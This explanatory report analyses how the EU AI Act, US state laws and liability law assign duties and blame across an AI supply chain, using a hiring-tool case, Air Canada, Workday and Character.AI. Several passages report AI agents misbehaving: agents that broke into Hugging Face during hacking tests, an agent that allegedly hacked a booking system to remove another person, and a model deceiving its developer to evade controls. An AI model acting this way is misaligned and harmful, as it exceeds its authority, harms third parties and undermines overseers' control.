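A vendor that ought to announce an update may keep quiet about it unless a contract or law requires an announcement. Laws place such duties on different parties. The EU's AI Act covers every firm in the hiring case except, probably, the labelling contractor. Laws in California and New York focus on the largest model developers, while Colorado focuses on firms that make or use tools for important decisions about people.

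### Three roles in the AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, providers of finished systems, and deployers. A firm that puts a product on the market under its own name is the provider, even if it had another company develop the product or gives it away free, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*.

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for systems apply to those classed as high-risk because of their use. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example.

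The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a tool almost identical to the retailer's. It compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces a list, such as the top five candidates. Recruiters can overrule it, but it is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by adding a human reviewer. Splitting a ranking tool into small modules that each look harmless would not avoid it either, because the Commission would treat the combination as one system.

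Software that only schedules interviews or organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt. Software that looks for bias in past, anonymised hiring decisions is also exempt, so a firm can build a tool to check for age bias without taking on the full high-risk duties.

In the hiring case, the duties would fall roughly as follows:

| Party | Role in the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and tell firms that build on it what it can and cannot do. If the model poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk. |
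| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the data for bias, write documentation and instructions, make human oversight possible, and assess compliance before selling the tool. |
| Retailer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, give oversight to competent staff with authority, monitor the tool, keep its logs, and tell applicants about it. |

This division of duties mostly matches what each party can control, but it leaves out the retailer's most useful check, comparing shortlisting rates by age. The Act requires deployers to monitor a system according to its instructions for use, which the software firm writes. The firm therefore has a lot of influence over whether the retailer must make the comparison, although the retailer must still obey ordinary discrimination law.

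The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to let deployers of high-risk systems process specially protected personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously, only providers of these systems had this permission. Age is not specially protected, so the retailer never needed the permission to compare age groups.

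### When someone else becomes the provider

Article 25 of the Act covers firms that change or rebrand someone else's system. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
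- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, which can be a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The software firm is the provider of the ranking tool from the start, because it sells the tool under its own name. Its fine-tuning used far less than a third of the computing that went into the original model, so it does not also become a model provider. The high-risk rules apply to the tool however little training the firm did.

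The retailer could become a provider in any of the three ways. For example, it might call the tool "ShopHire" and offer it to its franchisees. Or it might buy software that only organises CVs and use it to score applicants, which changes the software's purpose.

Substantial modification is harder to judge. The Act defines it, roughly, as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Choosing how many names the tool shows would not normally count. Retraining it on last year's applications might, unless the software firm had offered retraining as a feature and assessed it beforehand. The rule therefore rewards providers for anticipating what customers will change.

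### What the first provider must hand over

If the retailer becomes the provider, the software firm is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the retailer. The original Act required the firm to supply the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The 2026 amendment specifies that, where relevant, the firm must supply technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, tell the retailer about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

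The retailer could learn from the documentation that the tool was trained on ten years of hiring decisions. With test access, the retailer could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. The duty to disclose failure modes is weaker because it covers only known failures, so a software firm that never tested for age bias has nothing to disclose about it. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, but a firm whose original product was not high-risk had no such duty.

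The first provider can also avoid having to cooperate or hand over documents by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a firm that makes scheduling software and does not want it used to rank people. But a customer who ignores the warning then has a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out, and the job applicants bear the consequences.

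Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list by name, so the model developer now clearly owes the software firm such an agreement. Standard terms that disclaim everything would not meet this requirement. The software firm is still the weaker party, and the developer may often invoke the trade secret protection that Article 25 preserves. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would help small firms that cannot afford to negotiate.

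Suppliers of free and open-source tools do not need an agreement, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how a developer that publishes its model's weights could reach an agreement with everyone who downloads them, though a licence might be enough. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the Act's exemption of most open models from documentation duties.

Written agreements also reach only as far as a firm's direct suppliers. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the provider of a high-risk system may be unable to identify every upstream supplier, let alone contract with them all. CERRE proposes passing information along existing contracts and adding public disclosure, confidential exchange and, for the most sensitive material, disclosure to regulators. That is realistic, but a warning that has to pass through four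 firms can stop at any of them. The proposal would also do little in CERRE's example of the hospital whose ward monitor relied on another vendor's risk scores, because both vendors had contracts with the hospital but probably none with each other.

### A general assistant in the HR department

The Act is harder to apply when nobody buys a hiring tool. Suppose the retailer gives its office staff a general-purpose assistant, and people in HR start pasting CVs into it and asking which candidate is best.

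According to the law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the user of such an assistant decides its specific purpose. A user who chooses a high-risk purpose may therefore take on a provider's duties under Article 25. The retailer would then need to assess and document a system it did not build and cannot inspect.

Under the draft guidelines, however, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of an assistant's intended purpose if the vendor's contracts, advertising and documentation present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude those uses. The assistant would then already be high-risk. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service would not help a vendor whose advertisements show recruiters using the product. DLA Piper thinks this standard may be hard to meet, since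 many vendors promote their assistants for HR work.

The vendor's marketing therefore largely determines who has the duties:

| How the vendor presents the assistant | Likely provider | Position of the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Good for everything, including HR | The vendor | It is a deployer and can expect instructions and documentation. |
| Good for everything, with one exclusion in the terms of service | Probably still the vendor | It is probably a deployer, though the vendor may dispute this. |
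| Clear and consistent exclusion of hiring everywhere | Possibly the retailer | It may have a provider's duties and no right to the vendor's documents. |

The draft rule seems right about vendors, because a company that earns money from recruiters should not be able to disown them in the small print. The last row is more troubling. A manager who tells the whole HR department to rank applicants with the assistant has changed its purpose in any ordinary sense. It is less clear that one employee has done so by asking it to compare two CVs. That single question might fit better under the Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning a predictable use outside the intended purpose. A sensible dividing line would be whether the employer ordered the practice, or knew of it and let it continue.

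Staff training could prevent some of these cases, but the 2026 amendment weakened the duty to provide it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

Enforcement could also be split between regulators. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, while national authorities supervise most outside deployers. A single complaint about the assistant might therefore involve both the AI Office, for the vendor, and a national authority, for the retailer.

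### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. Those for the listed sensitive uses, including hiring, apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026), and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027). Lawmakers separated the AI amendment from a larger package of digital reforms so that the delay would take effect before August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

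Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, the authoritative record, dates the Parliament's decision to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, and the Journal published it on 24 July.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself time. That is true of the deadlines, but firms can demand specific items from the new list of what a first provider must hand over.

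The guidelines that should settle the hard cases under Article 25 are also late. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that the Commission announced in December 2025 that it would develop guidance on value-chain responsibilities during 2026. It was still preparing the guidance in May 2026, and this does not appear to have come out by early December. The classification guidelines that cover the ranking tool and the assistant are a non-binding draft from May.

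### State laws in the United States

California and New York focus on model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model they release, including their assessment of those risks. For models they use internally, they must send summaries of their risk assessments to the state.

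Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it as a loss of control, although a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count separately.

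New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, is now similar to California's law and takes effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature first passed a version that would also have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law relies on published plans and reports instead.

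Neither law would have much bearing on the retailer's rankings, but Colorado's would. Its 2024 AI law required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required deployers to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed that law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit.

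Under Colorado's law, the software firm is most obviously the "developer" in the hiring case. It must tell the retailer about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. It must explain the tool's role to those it rejects, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
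|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Large model developers | Large model developers | Makers and users of decision tools |
| Main concern | Catastrophic harm | Catastrophic harm | Unfair or unexplained decisions about people |
| Main method | Published plans and incident reports | Published plans and incident reports | Documentation, notices and human review |
| Who acts in the hiring case | At most the model developer, on other risks | At most the model developer, on other risks | The software firm and the retailer |

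Colorado's new law gives a rejected applicant some recourse against the retailer, but it no longer requires either firm to check for discrimination in advance. An older applicant may receive an accurate explanation of their own low score and never learn that the tool generally gives older people low scores.

Federal politicians have tried to override state laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump criticised Colorado's law by name in an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, would need an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law conflicts with the state's.

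### Regulating models or regulating uses

These laws reflect a long dispute about what to regulate. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that regulators should regulate applications and not the underlying technology. He compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. In his view, the motor's maker cannot ensure that nobody builds a bomb with it, and a law that punished the maker would mostly reduce the number of motors made.

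Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish advertising from an attempt to steal passwords. The difference lies in who receives the email and what is attached to it, and the model has access to neither. Defences therefore often work better further downstream, for example in the recipient's email filter.

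Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models but mainly requires transparency.

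An experiment by Anthropic supports the view that context matters. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the company had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. A later version with better oversight did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Testing the model alone would not have shown how people in a newsroom would treat it.

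Markus Anderljung and colleagues make the best-known case for regulating models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is available, and that models can spread quickly through theft or open release. If so, a regulator who waits for a harmful use may act too late. The motor comparison is weak here because a model, unlike a motor, could help its buyer design the rest of the bomb.

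The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence for their side, because it happened before there was any application to regulate. The hiring case supports the other side, because a model that passes every test for weapons and hacking can still rate younger applicants higher.

The two sides are therefore partly talking about different harms. Model developers should bear the duties when the danger comes from an ability that many users could exploit or from the developer's own tests, while those who build and use a product should bear them when the harm depends on the setting. The AI Act already combines the two approaches, which makes it complicated but is probably better than choosing one.

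Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, its risks stay fairly stable, and the parties have distinct roles. An agent that picks its own tools and partners undermines all three assumptions. Many agents also fall outside the Act's high-risk category because they have no listed use. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure by providers can solve the problem of many hands, and they call for closer monitoring by public institutions.

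*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, 2025) suggests regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, and using features such as research spending to decide which companies are covered. The rules would then apply to a company's internal tests and security as well as its finished models. California's revenue threshold is a small step toward this approach. The proposal does not address the retailer's problem, so it could replace the rules for models but not those for uses.

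### Who the laws leave out

None of these laws gives data workers a role. The AI Act does mention their work, but it makes providers of high-risk systems responsible for having proper practices for labelling and cleaning data. This is reasonable because most workers control little of the process.

The Act covers the data workers' employer only slightly more than it covers the workers. A labelling contractor that served the software firm directly would probably need a written agreement, because it would be supplying a service for a high-risk system. In the hiring case, the contractor instead serves the model developer, and the software firm may not know that the contractor exists. Even where an agreement is necessary, its purpose is to help the provider comply, so it would not have to include fair pay, an explanation of what the data is for, or a way for workers to question an instruction.

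Workers who report a fault also get uneven protection. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only the developer's employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who labels data for a contractor does not qualify. EU whistleblower law also covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, and it applies to breaches of the AI Act. But a worker in Venezuela would find it hard to use, and a guideline that favours energetic language may not breach the Act.

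## Who is liable when an AI system causes harm?

AI laws are mostly meant to prevent harm, and a regulator can fine a firm under them while the rejected applicants receive nothing. To seek compensation, the applicants need liability law, under which a court decides who pays after the harm has happened. Most of its principles are older than computers, and judges are now working out how to apply them to an AI supply chain.

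### Three grounds for a claim

A party is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes a harm it should have foreseen. The injured person normally has to prove the carelessness, the harm and the causal link between them.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

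Under responsibility for an agent, one party is liable for what another does on its behalf. Employers, for example, generally have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves.

Strict liability took hold because people injured by complex products struggled to prove that the maker had been careless, according to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022). It eases that burden, but the injured person must still prove causation, which may be hard when an AI system can have a dozen kinds of contributor, including annotators. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers market share liability, under which makers of the same kind of product share a loss in proportion to their sales when nobody can tell whose product caused it. That would suit interchangeable products better than a supply chain in which each firm contributes something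 different.

An employer is normally liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a legal wrong, but an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be careless in the legal sense. To hold a company responsible, a court has to treat the system's output as the company's own act or find a person or firm that counts as the company's agent.

### What each party could have foreseen

Negligence depends on foresight, and developers can rarely predict a particular output. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects lawsuits over AI agents to depend on how broadly each side describes the risk. The injured person will describe it in general terms, such as the danger of letting software act unsupervised, while the developer will describe the exact chain of events and argue that nobody could have imagined it. Abungu argues that excusing developers because the chain was new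 or obscure would misplace responsibility.

Long before AI, courts had to decide who was liable for harm that happened in an unexpected way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a line of cases in which the kind of harm had to be foreseeable but the exact way it happened did not. In one, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in, and the explosion badly burned a boy. The Post Office was liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, even though the explosion was not.

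In *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor apply similar reasoning to the AI supply chain. They draw on system safety, an approach to accidents that examines how people, equipment and organisations work together. They treat an AI hazard as a set of conditions, such as what the system lets people do, where they use it and how the firms around it are organised. Looking instead for one wrong output with one technical cause makes the harm seem much harder to foresee than it was.

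In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser gives companion chatbots as an example. No one could have predicted the message that encouraged a particular user to self-harm. But emotional dependence and encouragement to self-harm were foreseeable, because some companies marketed these chatbots to people with poor mental health, let children use them and offered personas such as a "possessive girlfriend", and because computer scientists had known since the 1960s that people grow attached to even very simple chat programs.

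Fraser and Suzor also argue that parties in different positions can foresee different things and take different kinds of care. In the hiring case, the developer could foresee that customers would use a model good at judging text to judge people. Reasonable care might mean testing the model for common biases and publishing the results. The software firm could foresee that past hiring decisions would reflect past preferences, and the retailer could foresee that its managers would stop reading after the first twenty names. None of the three needed to foresee that the tool would put a particular applicant in 41st place. The data workers could foresee very little of this.

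This approach could make foreseeability too easy to prove, since in hindsight almost any harm belongs to some predictable kind. The dispute would then be about how much care was reasonable. That is probably a better question, because a court can compare what a precaution would have cost with the harm it would have prevented. Causation would still be hard to prove. An applicant may show that the software firm should have tested for age bias but be unable to show that a better tool would have got them an interview.

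### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economist Steven Shavell analysed liability as an incentive. A party that must pay for a harm will spend money to prevent it as long as prevention costs less than the payments it expects to avoid. The choice of who is liable therefore affects how much harm happens, as well as who bears the cost.

Suppose 500 firms use products built on the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of an accident that costs other people €1 million. The expected harm is 500 × 0.01 × €1 million, or €5 million a year. The developer could halve the chance of an accident at every firm by spending €300,000 a year. Or each firm could halve its own chance with a check that costs €4,000 a year, which comes to €2 million for all 500. Either measure would prevent an expected €2.5 million of harm a year.

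| Who is liable | What they do | Prevention | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | €0 | €5 million | €5 million |
| Only the 500 firms, which cannot bargain with the developer | Each firm runs its own check. | €2 million | €2.5 million | €4.5 million |
| Only the developer | It fixes the model. | €0.3 million | €2.5 million | €2.8 million |

When only the firms are liable, each one sensibly spends €4,000 to avoid an expected €5,000 in payments. The developer doesn't make the cheaper fix, because it would spend €300,000 and save nothing. Together, the firms spend €1.7 million a year more than the developer would have.

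Bargaining could solve this. If each firm paid the developer €600, the 500 payments would cover the fix. But most firms buy on standard terms, often through an integrator, and they cannot easily tell whether the developer has done the work. Each firm would also do best if it paid nothing and the other 499 paid.

The case for holding the developer liable disappears if only one customer can see the fault. Suppose a retailer stores CVs in a format that scrambles the dates of any job before 2000, so the ranking tool undervalues people with long careers. This raises the yearly chance that the retailer's use of the tool causes a €1 million loss by nine percentage points, which adds €90,000 a year in expected harm. The retailer could find the fault with a €5,000 check, but the developer would have to inspect the data of all 500 customers, at a cost of €2.5 million. If only the developer is liable,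 it will pay the expected €90,000 a year instead of inspecting the data, and the retailer will have no reason to check. The developer will compensate the victims, but the fault will remain and continue to harm people.

Dividing the loss can deal with both faults. The developer will fix the model if its share of the €2.5 million is more than €300,000, or 12%. The retailer will check its files if its share of the €90,000 is more than €5,000, or about 6%. Any developer share between 12% and 94% would therefore work. The range is this wide because both precautions cost much less than the harm. If the developer's fix cost €2 million, it would pay off only if the developer bore more than 80% of the loss.

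Shavell also pointed out that liability has less effect on parties that cannot pay. A firm worth €200,000 can lose no more than that, so the €4,000 check would save it only €1,000 a year in expected payments. The firm would be better off financially if it skipped the check and risked bankruptcy. Small integrators and fine-tuners may be in this position, which gives injured people one reason to sue companies further upstream.

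### When the chatbot speaks for the company

Courts have found it easiest to hold a company liable when it offers an AI system to the public itself. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for bereaved travellers, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024. It held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The tribunal awarded only about C$650, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts.

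In June 2026 a court in Munich ruled that Google was liable for the AI summaries above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Search engines have often avoided liability for results because they were pointing to other people's words, but a summary rewrites those words. Schneier leaves open whether the ruling will hold.

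Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10% and five trillion searches a year. This is an upper bound, since it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors do no harm, but one summary wrongly identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and his lawsuit in Ontario is ongoing.

Schneier concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise a company could replace its writers or doctors with AI and escape liability for the same mistakes. This argument is strong against companies like Air Canada but weaker against individuals. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.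 If the agent acted for him, he might owe that person compensation for a break-in he did not foresee, even though the developer was much better placed to prevent it.

### Claims against suppliers

Neither the Air Canada nor the Google ruling divided responsibility across a supply chain. Two American cases come closer to doing so, and one is very similar to the hiring case.

Workday's software screens job applications for many employers. After more than a hundred rejections, Derek Mobley, an applicant over 40, sued the company, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed because US discrimination statutes also apply to an employer's agents. The judge reasoned that employers had allegedly handed part of their hiring to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants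 and rejected others. The maker of a spreadsheet that sorts applicants exactly as the employer instructs would not be an agent.

The party that gives the orders is usually responsible for what its agent does. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a judge allowed job applicants to bring a claim against the agent itself, treating Workday as an agent of the employers that use its hiring software, even though the applicants never dealt with Workday directly. In May 2025 the judge also allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim as a group. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

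The software firm in the hiring case could face the same kind of claim. The model developer probably could not, because it supplied a general-purpose model and no employer had asked it to choose applicants.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* involved a company further up the supply chain. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies and Google, where Character's founders had worked on the underlying technology before leaving to start the company. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

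The claim against Google relied on the rules for component makers. In US law, a component maker can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. The judge found that Garcia had alleged enough about Google's involvement for the claim to proceed. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

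The case suggests that a US court will consider a claim against a model's supplier, but Google's alleged connection with Character.AI was unusually close. A developer that sells API access on standard terms to thousands of firms takes little part in any one product, so an injured person would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

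In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive settles several of these questions by statute. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Blycha and colleagues note that courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after the sale.

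| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the finished product | It is liable if the product is defective and causes injury. |
| Maker of a component, such as a model | It is also liable if the manufacturer built the component in and the component made the product defective. |
| Firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control | It is liable as the manufacturer of the modified product. |
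| Deployer | It is not liable under the directive unless it also has one of the other roles, but it may still be negligent under national law. |

If several parties are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and that party can then try to recover part of it from the others. A contract, such as a developer's terms, may affect which firm finally bears the loss, but it cannot take away the injured person's claim.

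The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

These rules would matter in CERRE's example of the hospital whose ward monitor relied on another vendor's risk scores. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, so the risk-score vendor could not defend itself by pointing out that the original version worked. It could argue that its update made the scores more accurate and was not a defect. The patient might then have a better claim against the monitor's maker, because courts must also consider how connected products can be expected to affect each other.

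The directive would not help the older applicants. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses by themselves. The applicants would have to rely on discrimination law. The retailer is the obvious defendant in such a claim, regardless of who counts as the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act.

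The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Mozilla's *Civil Liability Along the AI Value Chain* (2025) recommends rules with a similar aim, under which every firm in the chain could be liable for its own fault, and claimants would get better access to evidence and a lighter burden of proof. Mozilla would keep strict liability for some cases. The fault-based rules seem a better fit for biased hiring tools, because each firm's share of liability would depend on what it did, and applicants could not find that out without better access to evidence.

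### Bills in the US Congress

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Hawley's office. People could then bring federal claims against developers and deployers. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

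The break-in at Hugging Face turned attention to AI agents that hack. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that existing law struggles with computer crimes that no human intended. Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal statute on hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* ("US senators propose AI agent liability bill to guard against malicious automated attacks"), describes separate tests for the two main parties:

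- The operator of an agent would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- The developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent was able to hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

Both could face civil or criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

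OpenAI both developed and operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Under the operator's test, a prosecutor would have to show what the company knew about how the agents would behave, a point OpenAI disputes in California's lawsuit over the same events. The developer's test would be much easier to meet, because OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability and so knew they might have some. Only the safeguards would be in dispute.

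The test for developer liability is close to negligence, and some lawyers want a stricter standard. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends that Congress make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure. Strict liability has a clear advantage when an attack starts inside a developer's own tests, because outsiders have little chance of judging whether the precautions were reasonable. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers could discourage companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. This objection is stronger for a retailer using an agent it bought than for the company that trained the agent.

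In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). All of these bills face political obstacles. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will also lapse and have to be reintroduced.

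### Which harms companies expect to pay for

Liability can make a company more careful only if the company expects to bear some of the cost. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of which harms companies expect to pay for. Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about risks that matter financially. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and looked for the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after the event.

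In 950 of these incidents, half of the total, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver assistance, fewer than half of discrimination incidents, and only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In 82 discrimination incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and only one of these led to disclosure in the next filing.

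Disclosure also varied with a company's place in the supply chain. Companies that had only provided the system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 38% for those that had both provided and deployed it and 24% for those that had only deployed it. In one incident from the last group, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018 and injured workers. Amazon's filings did not mention the risk of such failures before or after the incident.

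Deployers may expect their suppliers to pay. Or they may cover AI under a general warning about faulty products, or AI may be too small a part of their business for investors to care. Allmendinger and colleagues also counted companies that had supplied only a component, such as the model inside another firm's product, but this added just 53 incidents. Suppliers could be involved in few incidents, but it seems more likely that news reports, on which the databases depend, seldom identify whose model a product used.

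Filings are an imperfect measure of liability because they show only what companies tell investors, and a harm that costs millions may be too small for Alphabet to mention. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the SEC sample except Alphabet. Language models did most of the classification, although their labels closely matched a human coder's on a subset.

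The share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies' own incidents do not seem to have prompted this improvement. Only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a type of risk came within a year of their own incident of that type. Most came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies began to warn about AI at about the same time.

A large legal bill may have more effect. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement of an Illinois privacy lawsuit. A single applicant who misses out on an interview has little to sue for and may never learn why. A group claim like the one against Workday can combine thousands of such losses into a sum that a company has to take seriously.

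## What do other industries do, and would it work for AI?

A group claim like the one against Workday comes only after the harm. Some industries with long supply chains try to settle who checks what before a product is in use. Carmakers sign agreements with their suppliers that divide up the safety work. The English health service requires both the supplier and the buyer of software to have a named health professional. Aviation regulators examine an aircraft's design before the aircraft may carry passengers.

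### Written agreements between carmakers and suppliers

A driver-assistance system may combine a camera from one supplier, a radar from another, and brake and engine controls from two more, but the carmaker is responsible for the whole system. The main standard for such systems is ISO 26262, which dates from 2011. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Companies face no fines for ignoring it, but Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* notes that car parts are hard to sell without it. Another revision is at the working-draft stage, according to the Serbian standards institute ISS.

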